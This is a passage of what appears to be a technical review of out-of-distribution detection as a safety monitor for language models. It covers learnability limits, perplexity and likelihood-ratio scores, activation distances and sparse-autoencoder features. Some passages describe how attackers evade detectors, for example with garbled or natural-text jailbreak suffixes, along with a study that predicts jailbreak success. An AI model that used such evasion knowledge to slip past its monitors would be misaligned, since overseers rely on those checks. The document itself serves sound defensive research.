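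An input that resembles a declared class can still be mistaken for a member of it. If a picture of a wolf has similarities of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.18 to "cat", it scores 0.14 and looks more familiar than the dog. Li and colleagues' classifier of cars and trucks made the same kind of mistake with dogs. Another reason for caution is that Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some accurate models trained on web images and captions were poor detectors.

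Safety engineers have long specified limits of this kind for physical systems. Oil and gas plant operators keep temperatures and pressures within set ranges. Designers of automated vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. They test the vehicle under those conditions and plan what it should do when it is about to leave them, such as hand over to a driver or stop safely.

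Simple rules can enforce many of these limits. A map can show whether a road is on the approved list, and a thermometer can show when ice is possible. A learned OOD detector is more useful for conditions that are hard to measure directly, such as an unfamiliar object on the road. Declaring a domain also lets the operator interpret an alarm as a sign that the tests no longer apply.

Dong and colleagues recommend something similar for language models. They think defining OOD inputs is more feasible when a model has a specific use, because the definition can then cover inputs that are irrelevant to the main task or very different from normal ones. They also want developers to build guardrails through a systematic process that starts with a specification, as standards for safety-critical software in cars and aircraft require.

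A declared task for a language model is still much less precise than a temperature range. For an airline, "questions about bookings" covers both a request to change a seat and a request to reveal another passenger's itinerary. The airline could explicitly forbid the second, but it would have to anticipate such requests.

### What familiar examples can teach a detector

Even with an agreed reference distribution, a detector has to learn its boundary from a limited number of examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) investigates when familiar examples alone are enough. It considers a set of possible domains. Each domain $D$ combines a familiar source, an unfamiliar source and the share of inputs that come from the unfamiliar one.

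A learning algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled examples $S$ from the familiar source and chooses a classifier $A(S)$ from an available set $\mathcal{H}$. The classifier gives each input either a familiar label or the label "OOD". Its risk $R_D$ is the average penalty for its mistakes in domain $D$. Detection is *learnable* if a single algorithm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n)$$

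for every domain in the set, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The second term is the lowest risk that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach. The algorithm therefore has to come close to the best available classifier whatever the unfamiliar source turns out to be, without seeing any examples from it.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the set contains every possible domain, except in the trivial case where all the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ divide inputs into familiar and OOD in the same way. The difficulty comes from overlapping sources.

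Suppose an airline's customers send message A half the time and message B half the time, while fraudsters send B half the time and C half the time. If the detector flags B, it stops half of the customers' messages. If it accepts B, it misses half of the fraudsters' messages. The better choice depends on how many messages come from fraudsters, which cannot be estimated from the customers' messages alone.

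More generally, detection is not learnable when three conditions hold. First, the share of OOD inputs can take any value from zero up to, but not including, one. Second, the sources of familiar and OOD inputs overlap in at least one domain. Third, in that domain, classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can bring the risk on familiar inputs as close to zero as desired, and can do the same for OOD inputs, though not necessarily with the same classifier. The airline example satisfies the third condition because accepting A and B makes no mistakes on customers, and flagging everything makes none on fraudsters.

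Detection can be unlearnable even if the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for the set of all non-overlapping domains when:

- for every input, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ labels it OOD;
- $\mathcal{H}$ has a finite VC dimension, which limits how flexibly its classifiers can divide inputs into familiar and OOD;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept as familiar.

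Detection is harder than ordinary classification in the sense that a finite VC dimension is normally enough to make classification learnable but does not guarantee that detection is. Fang and colleagues also study fully connected neural networks and detectors that use softmax or energy scores. They find that, under a mild condition on the penalties, some network architecture makes detection learnable across all non-overlapping domains if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

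Text of limited length meets this condition, but this helps little in practice. In a finite space, a detector can learn by accepting only the inputs in its training data and flagging everything else. If the sources do not overlap, it never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms disappear once it has seen nearly everything the familiar source produces. For a source as varied as human writing, that could take more text than people will ever write. Until then, the detector would flag inputs it has not seen, such as the question about the brillet.

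Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar sources and the inputs lie in a bounded space, detection is learnable if and only if a *compatibility condition* holds. For each familiar source and any small tolerance, one classifier must come within that tolerance of the lowest possible risk on familiar inputs and on OOD inputs. The same classifier must do this for every unfamiliar source that could accompany that familiar source. The condition restricts the unfamiliar sources as well as the classifier, so a designer cannot check it from familiar data alone.

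Detection is also learnable, with a suitable set of classifiers, if some minimum distance always separates familiar from OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection by this condition. They leave the theory of near-OOD tasks as an open question, since familiar and OOD inputs may overlap in these tasks and detection may then not be learnable. A minimum distance is a demanding assumption for safety monitoring, because a small change in wording can make a harmless request dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" differ by one word and a capital letter.

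In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the problem does not come only from having to choose a threshold. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere and that different situations need different ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory very pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which broadly requires one sample size to be enough for all the cases under consideration, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the necessary sample size vary from case to case. In several settings, OOD detection is learnable only in the weaker, non-uniform sense. A designer who does not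 know which case applies may still be unable to tell how many examples are enough.

### Blind spots that more data cannot remove

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a different limit, which applies even when the familiar distribution $P$ is known exactly. They consider a detector that computes a score $\phi(x)$ from one input at a time. If, with non-zero probability under $P$, the score does not fully identify the input, then there is a different source $Q$ for which the detector's recall equals its false positive rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 50%.

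The proof constructs a source whose inputs differ from those of $P$ but whose scores have the same distribution. For example, familiar inputs might be points on a map that form a round, bell-shaped cloud, with each point scored by its distance from the centre. Another source could produce the same distribution of distances with all its points due east of the centre. A detector that measured direction could easily tell the two sources apart, but it would miss other sources.

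The theorem implies that every such detector has at least one blind spot, but different detectors may have different ones. Combining several detectors can therefore help against particular unfamiliar sources. It cannot remove every blind spot, because a rule that combines several scores into one is itself a detector that the theorem covers.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that every detector has some chance of error if an OOD source sometimes produces inputs that the familiar source can also produce. In the airline example, message B limits the AUROC to 87.5%, even for a detector that uses the exact rates at which customers and fraudsters send each message.

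Image models that estimate how probable each picture is have a well-known failure. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, often give photographs of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own pictures. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that overlap between the two kinds of data explains this. They argue that nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, even after unlimited samples, so the models must be estimating the probabilities badly. That argument is much weaker for a model trained on the web, because web data include house numbers, ciphers and dangerous instructions.

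When sources overlap, a perfect model of the familiar data may be a poor detector. Suppose familiar users send a greeting 60% of the time and a question 40% of the time, while a spam program sends the greeting 90% of the time and the question 10%. A detector that gives less probable messages higher OOD scores will score the question above the greeting, and its AUROC is 35%. Reversing the scores gives 65%. The best score is a message's probability under the spam program divided by its probability under familiar users, but computing it requires knowing how often the spam program sends each message.

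If nobody can list the unfamiliar sources, no amount of familiar data is enough to show that a detector is reliable. The designer also has to assume something about OOD inputs, for example that they lie far from familiar ones or resemble a varied set of outliers. The theorems do not rule out good performance when such an assumption is true.

An out-of-distribution detector is more likely to catch accidents than attacks, because an attacker can look for inputs that it misses. Dong and colleagues describe an automated attack that adds a string of mostly garbled characters to a harmful request. A simple perplexity filter catches these strings, but later attacks use more natural text that is harder to detect.

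### Does the term still mean anything?

Some researchers doubt that the traditional idea of OOD data applies to general models. Lin and colleagues call the boundary "ill-defined" for vision-language models and consider definitions based on unseen categories impossible to verify. Choosing a narrower reference distribution, such as the fine-tuning data, does not fully answer this objection. A model that an airline has fine-tuned may still handle Morse code well, and an alarm based on the fine-tuning data would then show only that the airline did not expect Morse code. Safety researchers originally wanted to know when a model was facing conditions its training had not prepared it for, and a general model's preparation depends on all its training data.

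The opposite view is that "out of distribution" has always been relative to a reference distribution and still makes sense once someone specifies that reference. Yang and colleagues held that the application should determine which distribution matters, and Dong and colleagues' advice about specific uses is consistent with this. A medical assistant can treat tax questions as OOD even if its underlying model knows a lot about tax. An alarm then means the input falls outside the use the operator planned and tested, which is a good reason for caution whatever the model has learned.

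This second view is more convincing for systems with a narrow job. It helps less with a general assistant, whose intended task may be close to "anything harmless". Checking whether an input belongs to that task means judging whether it is harmful, which guard models already do. For such an assistant, the post-training safety data may be the most useful reference, because the model may not have learned to respond safely to inputs unlike those data. Usually only the developer can make that comparison, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of what the data cover.

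## How well do language models recognise unfamiliar text?

Once a developer has chosen a reference distribution, the detector has to score how unfamiliar each text is. The score can use the probability a language model gives the text, or the model's internal activations, which may differ between familiar and unfamiliar text. Researchers have tested both, mostly with narrow reference distributions such as newsgroup posts, film reviews or requests to a banking assistant. The best scores separate these almost perfectly from plainly different text, but much less reliably from similar text.

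### Perplexity

A language model processes a text one token at a time and gives each token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it, $x_{<t}$. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text. Perplexity turns the same numbers into an average over the text's $T$ tokens:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL}(x)=p(x)^{-1/T}$$

Suppose a model trained on sports reports gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4}\approx 3.2$. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. If the last token instead has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 30. A detector can use perplexity as its OOD score and flag any text above a threshold.

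Without the averaging, long texts look unfamiliar just because they are long, since each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, where posts from 20 Newsgroups were the familiar text and sentences from film reviews were OOD. The raw probability from Llama 2 7B gave an AUROC of 0.8%, because the review sentences were much shorter than the posts and so nearly always looked more familiar.

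Averaging also has a drawback, because a single strange word hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. If the improbable word above appears in a passage of 100 otherwise ordinary tokens, the perplexity rises only from 3.2 to about 3.5.

### Why probability is the wrong quantity

A more basic problem would remain even if a model knew the exact probability of every familiar text. As in the earlier example of the spam program, the best score also depends on how probable the text is under the unfamiliar source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* derives this from Bayes' rule:

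$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ covers all inputs, but dividing by the probability under the familiar source alone gives the same ranking. An input that is rare among familiar data but even rarer everywhere else is probably familiar.

Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The familiar inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, the same curve moved two units to the right. The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density at $x$ is $e^{2x-2}$.

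| $x$ | Density under the familiar source | OOD density divided by familiar density |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |

The numbers −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar source, so a detector that uses density gives them the same score. But −2 is about 400 times more likely to come from the familiar source than from the out-of-distribution (OOD) source, while 2 is about seven times more likely to come from the OOD source.

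This confusion lowers the AUROC from about 0.921 to about 0.855. The ratio rises with $x$, so the best possible detector ranks inputs by $x$. Its AUROC is the probability that a random OOD number exceeds a random familiar one. The difference between the two has mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is $\Phi(\sqrt{2})\approx 0.921$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A detector that uses the true density ranks the OOD number $y$ above the familiar number $x$ only when $|y|>|x|$, which happens when $y-x$ and $y+x$ have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is $0.921^2+0.079^2\approx 0.855$.

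A worse model of the familiar data can be a better detector. Suppose a developer fits a bell curve whose mean is far too low, say −100. Its density falls steadily as $x$ rises across the range of the data, so scoring by this density gives the same ranking as scoring by $x$, and the AUROC returns to 0.921. This works only because the fitted mean is too low and the OOD data lie above the familiar data. If the OOD numbers were centred on −2 instead, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.079.

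Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data. They modelled an image classifier's ImageNet features with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the model fitted the familiar features less well but got steadily better at detecting OOD images. They also trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of faces. The models that gave held-out faces a higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

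The best-known failure of this kind is the high likelihood that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign to images of house numbers, described earlier. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues concluded in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that likelihood alone cannot identify a model's training set or inputs like it. The models they tested seemed to capture the images' low-level statistics more than their meaning. They also showed that, for one simplified type of model, the effect would persist whatever the parameter values, so more training would not remove it.

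An input that a source almost never produces can have a higher probability than the inputs it usually produces. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 tries. Typical sequences contain some tails, and each of them is less probable than all heads. The endlessly repeated sentence mentioned earlier is a similar case. Li and colleagues consider testing for typicality instead of density, but note that "typical" has several definitions and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

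### Comparing a model with its parent

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues estimate $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ by letting a general language model stand for everything else. They start from a pretrained model with parameters $\theta$, fine-tune it on the reference data to get new parameters $\theta'$, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to a text:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

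Suppose the developer has fine-tuned the model on legal documents. A contract clause might have a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the pretrained model and $10^{-24}$ under the fine-tuned one, so its score, the ratio of the first to the second, is $10^{-6}$. A cake recipe might have probabilities of $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-33}$, for a score of 1,000. The ratio separates the two texts even though they have the same probability under the pretrained model. It also cancels much of the effect of length, and of material such as serial numbers that both models predict poorly.

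On this view, a detector that uses raw probability also assumes that every string of characters is equally likely in unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a monkey at a typewriter, whose output would be almost entirely gibberish. Most unfamiliar text that reaches a real system is ordinary language on another subject, which a pretrained model describes much better than the equal-likelihood assumption does.

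Others had already tried the ratio with much smaller models. In one comparison using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it did worse than a contrastive method. It did better when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference, its AUROC was between 99.5% and 100% for film reviews and for sentence pairs used to test logical inference. An earlier detector using the activations of RoBERTa, a 2019 model from the BERT family, had already reached 99% to 100% on the same tests, so they are too easy to show much difference between good methods.

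The next table gives AUROCs for harder tests, in which the familiar and OOD texts are both requests to a digital assistant, but of different types. The last column is for a version of the Mahalanobis score that, unlike the other two scores, uses training labels for the type of each familiar request.

| Dataset | Raw probability (Llama 2 7B) | Ratio (Llama 2 7B) | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
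| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

The ratio beat raw probability on all three datasets, but on CLINC150 its error rate was still 38% at the usual 95% threshold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help most on CLINC150 because it has 150 familiar types of request, compared with 13 in ROSTD and five in their version of SNIPS. A larger model with 13 billion parameters did no better on CLINC150.

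The likelihood ratio works well only when the pretrained model describes the unfamiliar text reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on spam, which they treated as OOD, after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on legitimate messages only. On emails from the company Enron, the ratio had an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 72.1% for raw probability. On text messages, raw probability did better, with 96.0% compared with 86.6% for the ratio. Senders of spam texts often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, which makes the messages look less like normal language. Random typing, the implicit comparison when raw probability is used, therefore describes them better than the pretrained Llama does. When the researchers fine-tuned the comparison model on spam as well, the ratio's AUROC on text messages rose to 100%, but the detector had then already seen examples of spam.

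Short questions pose a different difficulty because they contain few tokens to judge from. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and then computed the ratio for the answer. They found that a model specialised in mathematics tends to give strange answers to other questions. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, it calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. The table shows AUROCs for a mathematics model and a legal model with three sets of ordinary questions as OOD data.

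| Model | OOD questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SQuAD (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 63.8% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | BoolQ (yes or no) | 13.0% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| Mathematics | PIQA (everyday physics) | 96.8% | 92.1% | 98.8% |
| Law | SQuAD (general knowledge) | 24.6% | 90.8% | 39.2% |
| Law | BoolQ (yes or no) | 38.7% | 88.8% | 13.1% |
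| Law | PIQA (everyday physics) | 92.4% | 99.2% | 0.5% |

The ratio for the answer alone was the only one of these scores that never fell below 50%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is consistently the best choice, but for the mathematics model the score for the answer given the question did better every time. A developer with no OOD examples could not have known which score to use, and a wrong choice for the legal model would have ranked almost all everyday physics questions as more familiar than the legal ones. A monitor that scores answers also has to wait for the model to respond, although it can still withhold the answer.

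### Distances between activations

Detectors can also use a model's activations instead of its probabilities. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested this on LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the feature vector of the last token because LLaMA processes text from left to right, so only the last token's features can reflect the whole text. They then measured each new text's distance from familiar examples, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

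For text from plainly different datasets, these distances worked almost perfectly without fine-tuning. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the reference, every model had an AUROC of at least 99%. The softmax score, which had already failed on BART in Li and colleagues' test, had an AUROC of only 44% to 62% on newsgroup posts. This is because a model that has not learned the classification task often fails to answer with the name of a class.

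Liu and colleagues also split the requests within two CLINC150 domains by type. In banking, for example, a request to transfer money might be familiar and a question about an account balance might be OOD. The table gives results for the cosine distance.

| Model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR@95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 89.1% | 58.7% | 88.7% | 73.8% |
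| LLaMA 13B | 90.3% | 51.4% | 92.2% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 91.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% | 52.3% |
| LLaMA 65B | 95.6% | 20.0% | 97.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 14.7% | 97.8% | 4.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the smallest model accepted more than half of the unfamiliar requests as familiar, and even the largest accepted a fifth of those about banking. Fine-tuning the smallest model to name the type of each familiar request helped slightly more than making the model nine times larger. Larger models did better, which suggests that current models, which are far more capable than LLaMA 65B, would improve on these results. However, this trend comes from four old models of one family, tested on short, simple requests.

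Cosine distance also needed little reference data. With one familiar example per class, the fine-tuned 7B model still had AUROCs of 90.5% for banking and 91.0% for travel. Mahalanobis distance fell to 50%, because a single example cannot show how much a class varies.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to how widely LLaMA's feature vectors are spread. They measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of sentences, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It was above 0.99 for RoBERTa and around 0.5 for LLaMA 7B, so direction should carry more information in LLaMA. Results on the harder tests fit this explanation. After fine-tuning on the banking requests, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 79.3% with cosine distance, compared with 96.4% for LLaMA. RoBERTa mistook questions such as "what are my bills this month" for questions about a bank balance. LLaMA usually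 got these right, but it also failed on "what is the balance on my bills". The spread matters less in easy cases, since RoBERTa had an AUROC of 99.8% on newsgroup posts even though its vectors were crowded together.

Operators often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which saves memory. When Liu and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B to 8-bit numbers, the AUROC of the cosine distance on film reviews fell from 99.0% to 96.0%. An operator who compresses a model after testing its detector should test the detector again.

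### Does fine-tuning help or harm detection?

Fine-tuning improved detection on the banking data, but it can also make detection worse. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by Uppaal, Hu and Li in which pretrained models were better at detecting OOD text from a different dataset when they had not been fine-tuned.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the kind of shift. For semantic shift, they left some classes of news story or user request out of training. For covariate shift, they kept the task the same and changed the source, for instance from short film reviews to long ones. They used RoBERTa with 110 million parameters and scored texts by the Mahalanobis distance.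 Fine-tuning raised the average AUROC for semantic shift from 74.2% to 88.5%, but lowered it for covariate shift from 93.3% to 72.3%. Perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 did worse than RoBERTa without fine-tuning on both, with 61.0% for semantic shift and 74.3% for covariate shift.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in detection to fine-tuning, which they think erases information the task does not need. The short reviews average 19 tokens and the long ones 230, so length alone nearly separates them, but it is little help in judging whether a review is positive. While fine-tuning the model on short reviews, they repeatedly tested how well its features revealed a sentence's length and whether two of its words had been swapped. Both kinds of information faded, and detection of long reviews got worse at the same time. This also makes the pretrained model's good results less encouraging,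 since a detector that relies mostly on length is not much use as a safety monitor.

The results for LLaMA seem to contradict this, because Liu and colleagues saw no such damage when they trained the model to write out the name of the class. Detection did suffer when they attached a conventional classifier instead, so the method of fine-tuning probably matters. But when short reviews were the reference, Liu and colleagues left the long reviews out of their tests, reasoning that both belong to the same task. Chen and colleagues found harm in exactly that comparison, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to.

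A monitor could use both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues put the distances from the two models on a common scale and averaged them. Across all their tests, the share of OOD texts accepted was on average about 8 percentage points lower than with the best earlier method. The combined method requires a second pass through a model, and on some kinds of shift it does worse than the better of the two models alone.

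### What averaging hides

Many activation detectors average the features of all the tokens in a text, which causes the same problem as averaging their probabilities. *AP-OOD*, which was designed mainly for text, gives a simple example. Every familiar text has two tokens, one with features near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one token near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them, even though their individual tokens are different.

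AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. For each learned vector $w$, it gives more weight to tokens whose features $z_s$ match $w$:

$$\bar z_w=\sum_s \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta\, w^\top z_{r}}}\; z_s$$

The detector then measures how far each weighted average is from its usual value in the reference data. When $\beta$ is 0, every token has the same weight and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In a version of the two-token example, training moved $w$ to one of the places where familiar tokens lie. Every familiar text has a token there and no OOD text does, so the detector separated the two groups perfectly.

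The largest gains came on news summaries. The base model was PEGASUS, a 2020 summarisation model, fine-tuned on BBC articles. The table gives AUROCs for four kinds of OOD text. Perplexity here is calculated on the summary the model wrote, while the other scores use features of the input.

| OOD text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 41.7% | 69.0% | 97.5% |
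| Articles from 38 other publications | 52.9% | 86.4% | 98.5% |
| Reddit posts | 82.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Casual dialogues | 77.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Averaging the tokens did little harm to detection on Reddit posts and dialogues, which are very different from BBC articles, but it did a lot of harm on news from other publishers. Another trained detector that still averages the tokens reached only 75.8% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so most of the improvement probably comes from looking at tokens separately.

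The gain was much smaller for translation from English to French. The average AUROC over eight kinds of OOD text rose from 71.0% to 74.8%, and the AUROC on one collection of news was only 56.4%. Perplexity was competitive on translation, averaging 72.3%. The researchers suggest that this is because a sentence has few correct translations, whereas an article has many good summaries. A summarisation model can therefore be uncertain about its next word even when the article is familiar.

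All these models are small by current standards, including the 160-million-parameter model that the researchers used to check that the method works on the same general design as today's chatbots. The researchers say that undisclosed training data and training in several phases are obstacles to using the method on large language models. Both obstacles again make it hard to choose a reference.

### Counting unusual features

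Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided that problem by training a model on text whose contents they knew. They trained a 25-million-parameter model that reads one character at a time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so text with typos is clearly OOD for this model.

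They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In this case, 512 activations became a choice of 4,096 features, only some of which are active for any given token. If $x$ now stands for the activations, $z_i$ for the strength of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}$ for the activations rebuilt from the features, the OOD score is

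$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median rebuilding error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of that data on which feature $i$ is active. The score is high if the features describe the activations poorly or if rare features are active. A feature with a strength of 1 adds 4.6 if it is active on 1% of the training data and nothing if it is active on half of it.

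With typos in 20% of the words, this score had an AUROC of 81.5%, compared with 76.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 57.3% for the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. With typos in 80% of the words, the figures were 99.9%, 98.2% and 78.4%. The new score therefore outperforms the Mahalanobis distance most clearly on mild corruption, but only by about five points.

The score also rose for Shakespeare and, to a lesser extent, for modern poetry. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo test with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, typos still raised the average score, from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped more than in the small model. The researchers think this is because Llama's much larger training corpus probably contains plenty of typos. The method worked better on the small model, where the researchers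 could be sure which text was unfamiliar, than on the kind of model that people use.

Suresh and colleagues also applied it to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Of 9,938 prompts, 4,571 succeeded against Llama 3.1. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Choosing the features this way made some gap inevitable, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

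Suresh and colleagues used the number of extra features to predict which jailbreaks would succeed, and were right 67.8% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 54% of the time. The test also has limited relevance to monitoring, because it compares jailbreaks only with one another. A monitor has to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests, which they did not set out to do.

The features were more useful for repairing the model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved closer to its features on unsuccessful ones. On held-out prompts, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. This defence relies on thousands of labelled jailbreaks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work against kinds of attack that nobody has collected.

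### Asking the model directly

A capable language model can reject an unfamiliar request without a separate score. A developer can list the types of request that a service supports and instruct the model to pick one or answer that none applies. The list serves as the reference distribution, and the model can use everything it has learned about language to decide, for example, whether a question about bills belongs under "bank balance".

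In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) tested language models on near-OOD requests. Small trained classifiers are good at identifying supported requests, while language models generalise better to unsupported ones. They therefore propose a hybrid in which a classifier helps with the first task and a language model helps with the second. They say the hybrid is efficient to run and lets developers use smaller language models without losing performance.

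*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also combines prompted language models with small fine-tuned models, mainly to save time. It compares seven language models with the small models, then tests a combined system that sends a request to a language model only when the small model is uncertain. With extra training examples of out-of-scope requests, this system came within 2% of the language models' accuracy and halved the delay. This approach is risky for a safety monitor because a small classifier can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar request and never pass it on.

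The wording of the prompt also affects which mistakes occur. In *Prompting for the Unknown*, language models caught more OOD requests with explicit prompting strategies, but a larger share of their flags were correct with implicit strategies. Many of their mistakes on OOD requests differed from those of conventional classifiers, so an operator could catch more unsupported requests by flagging anything that either the language model or the classifier rejects, though this would also produce more false alarms.

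## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the model will fail?

Operators usually flag unfamiliar inputs because the model might get them wrong, but a model can also handle such inputs well and fail on familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with a CIFAR-10 classifier and brightened test photographs.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
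|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
| Unfamiliar input | A very bright version of the cat photograph, still labelled "cat" | A brightened photograph of a dog, labelled "plane" |

A perfect OOD detector would accept both ordinary photographs and flag both bright ones. It would miss the model's error on the frog and raise a false alarm about the cat, which the model classifies correctly. It would similarly raise a false alarm about a harmless conversation in Swahili that a language model handles well. The detector works well as an error monitor only if most of the inputs it flags are ones the model gets wrong, like the dog.

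How often that happens depends on how much the inputs have changed. The classifier labeled 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Suppose a monitor receives 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and flags exactly the unfamiliar ones. These accuracies give the following results. The last row assumes photographs of unknown classes, for which the classifier has no correct label.

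| Unfamiliar photographs | Share of alarms that mark an error | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 19.6% | 75.7% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 44.8% | 87.7% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 62.1% | 90.8% |
| Unknown classes | 100% | 94.1% |

The detector catches a larger share of the errors when half the photographs come from unknown classes. If only 1% do, it catches just 14% of the errors, because nearly all the errors it misses occur on familiar photographs.

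### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Li and colleagues objected that a classifier's scores do not measure whether an input came from a different source. Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should not be trying to measure this anyway. They define the *scope* of a model $f$ as the inputs it gets right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor rejects every input outside the scope, whatever its source. The scope, unlike the boundary of the training distribution, changes when a developer replaces the model.

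To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues used three datasets as familiar inputs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained familiar photographs that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the network. They tested two networks on each pair, for a total of 54 tests.

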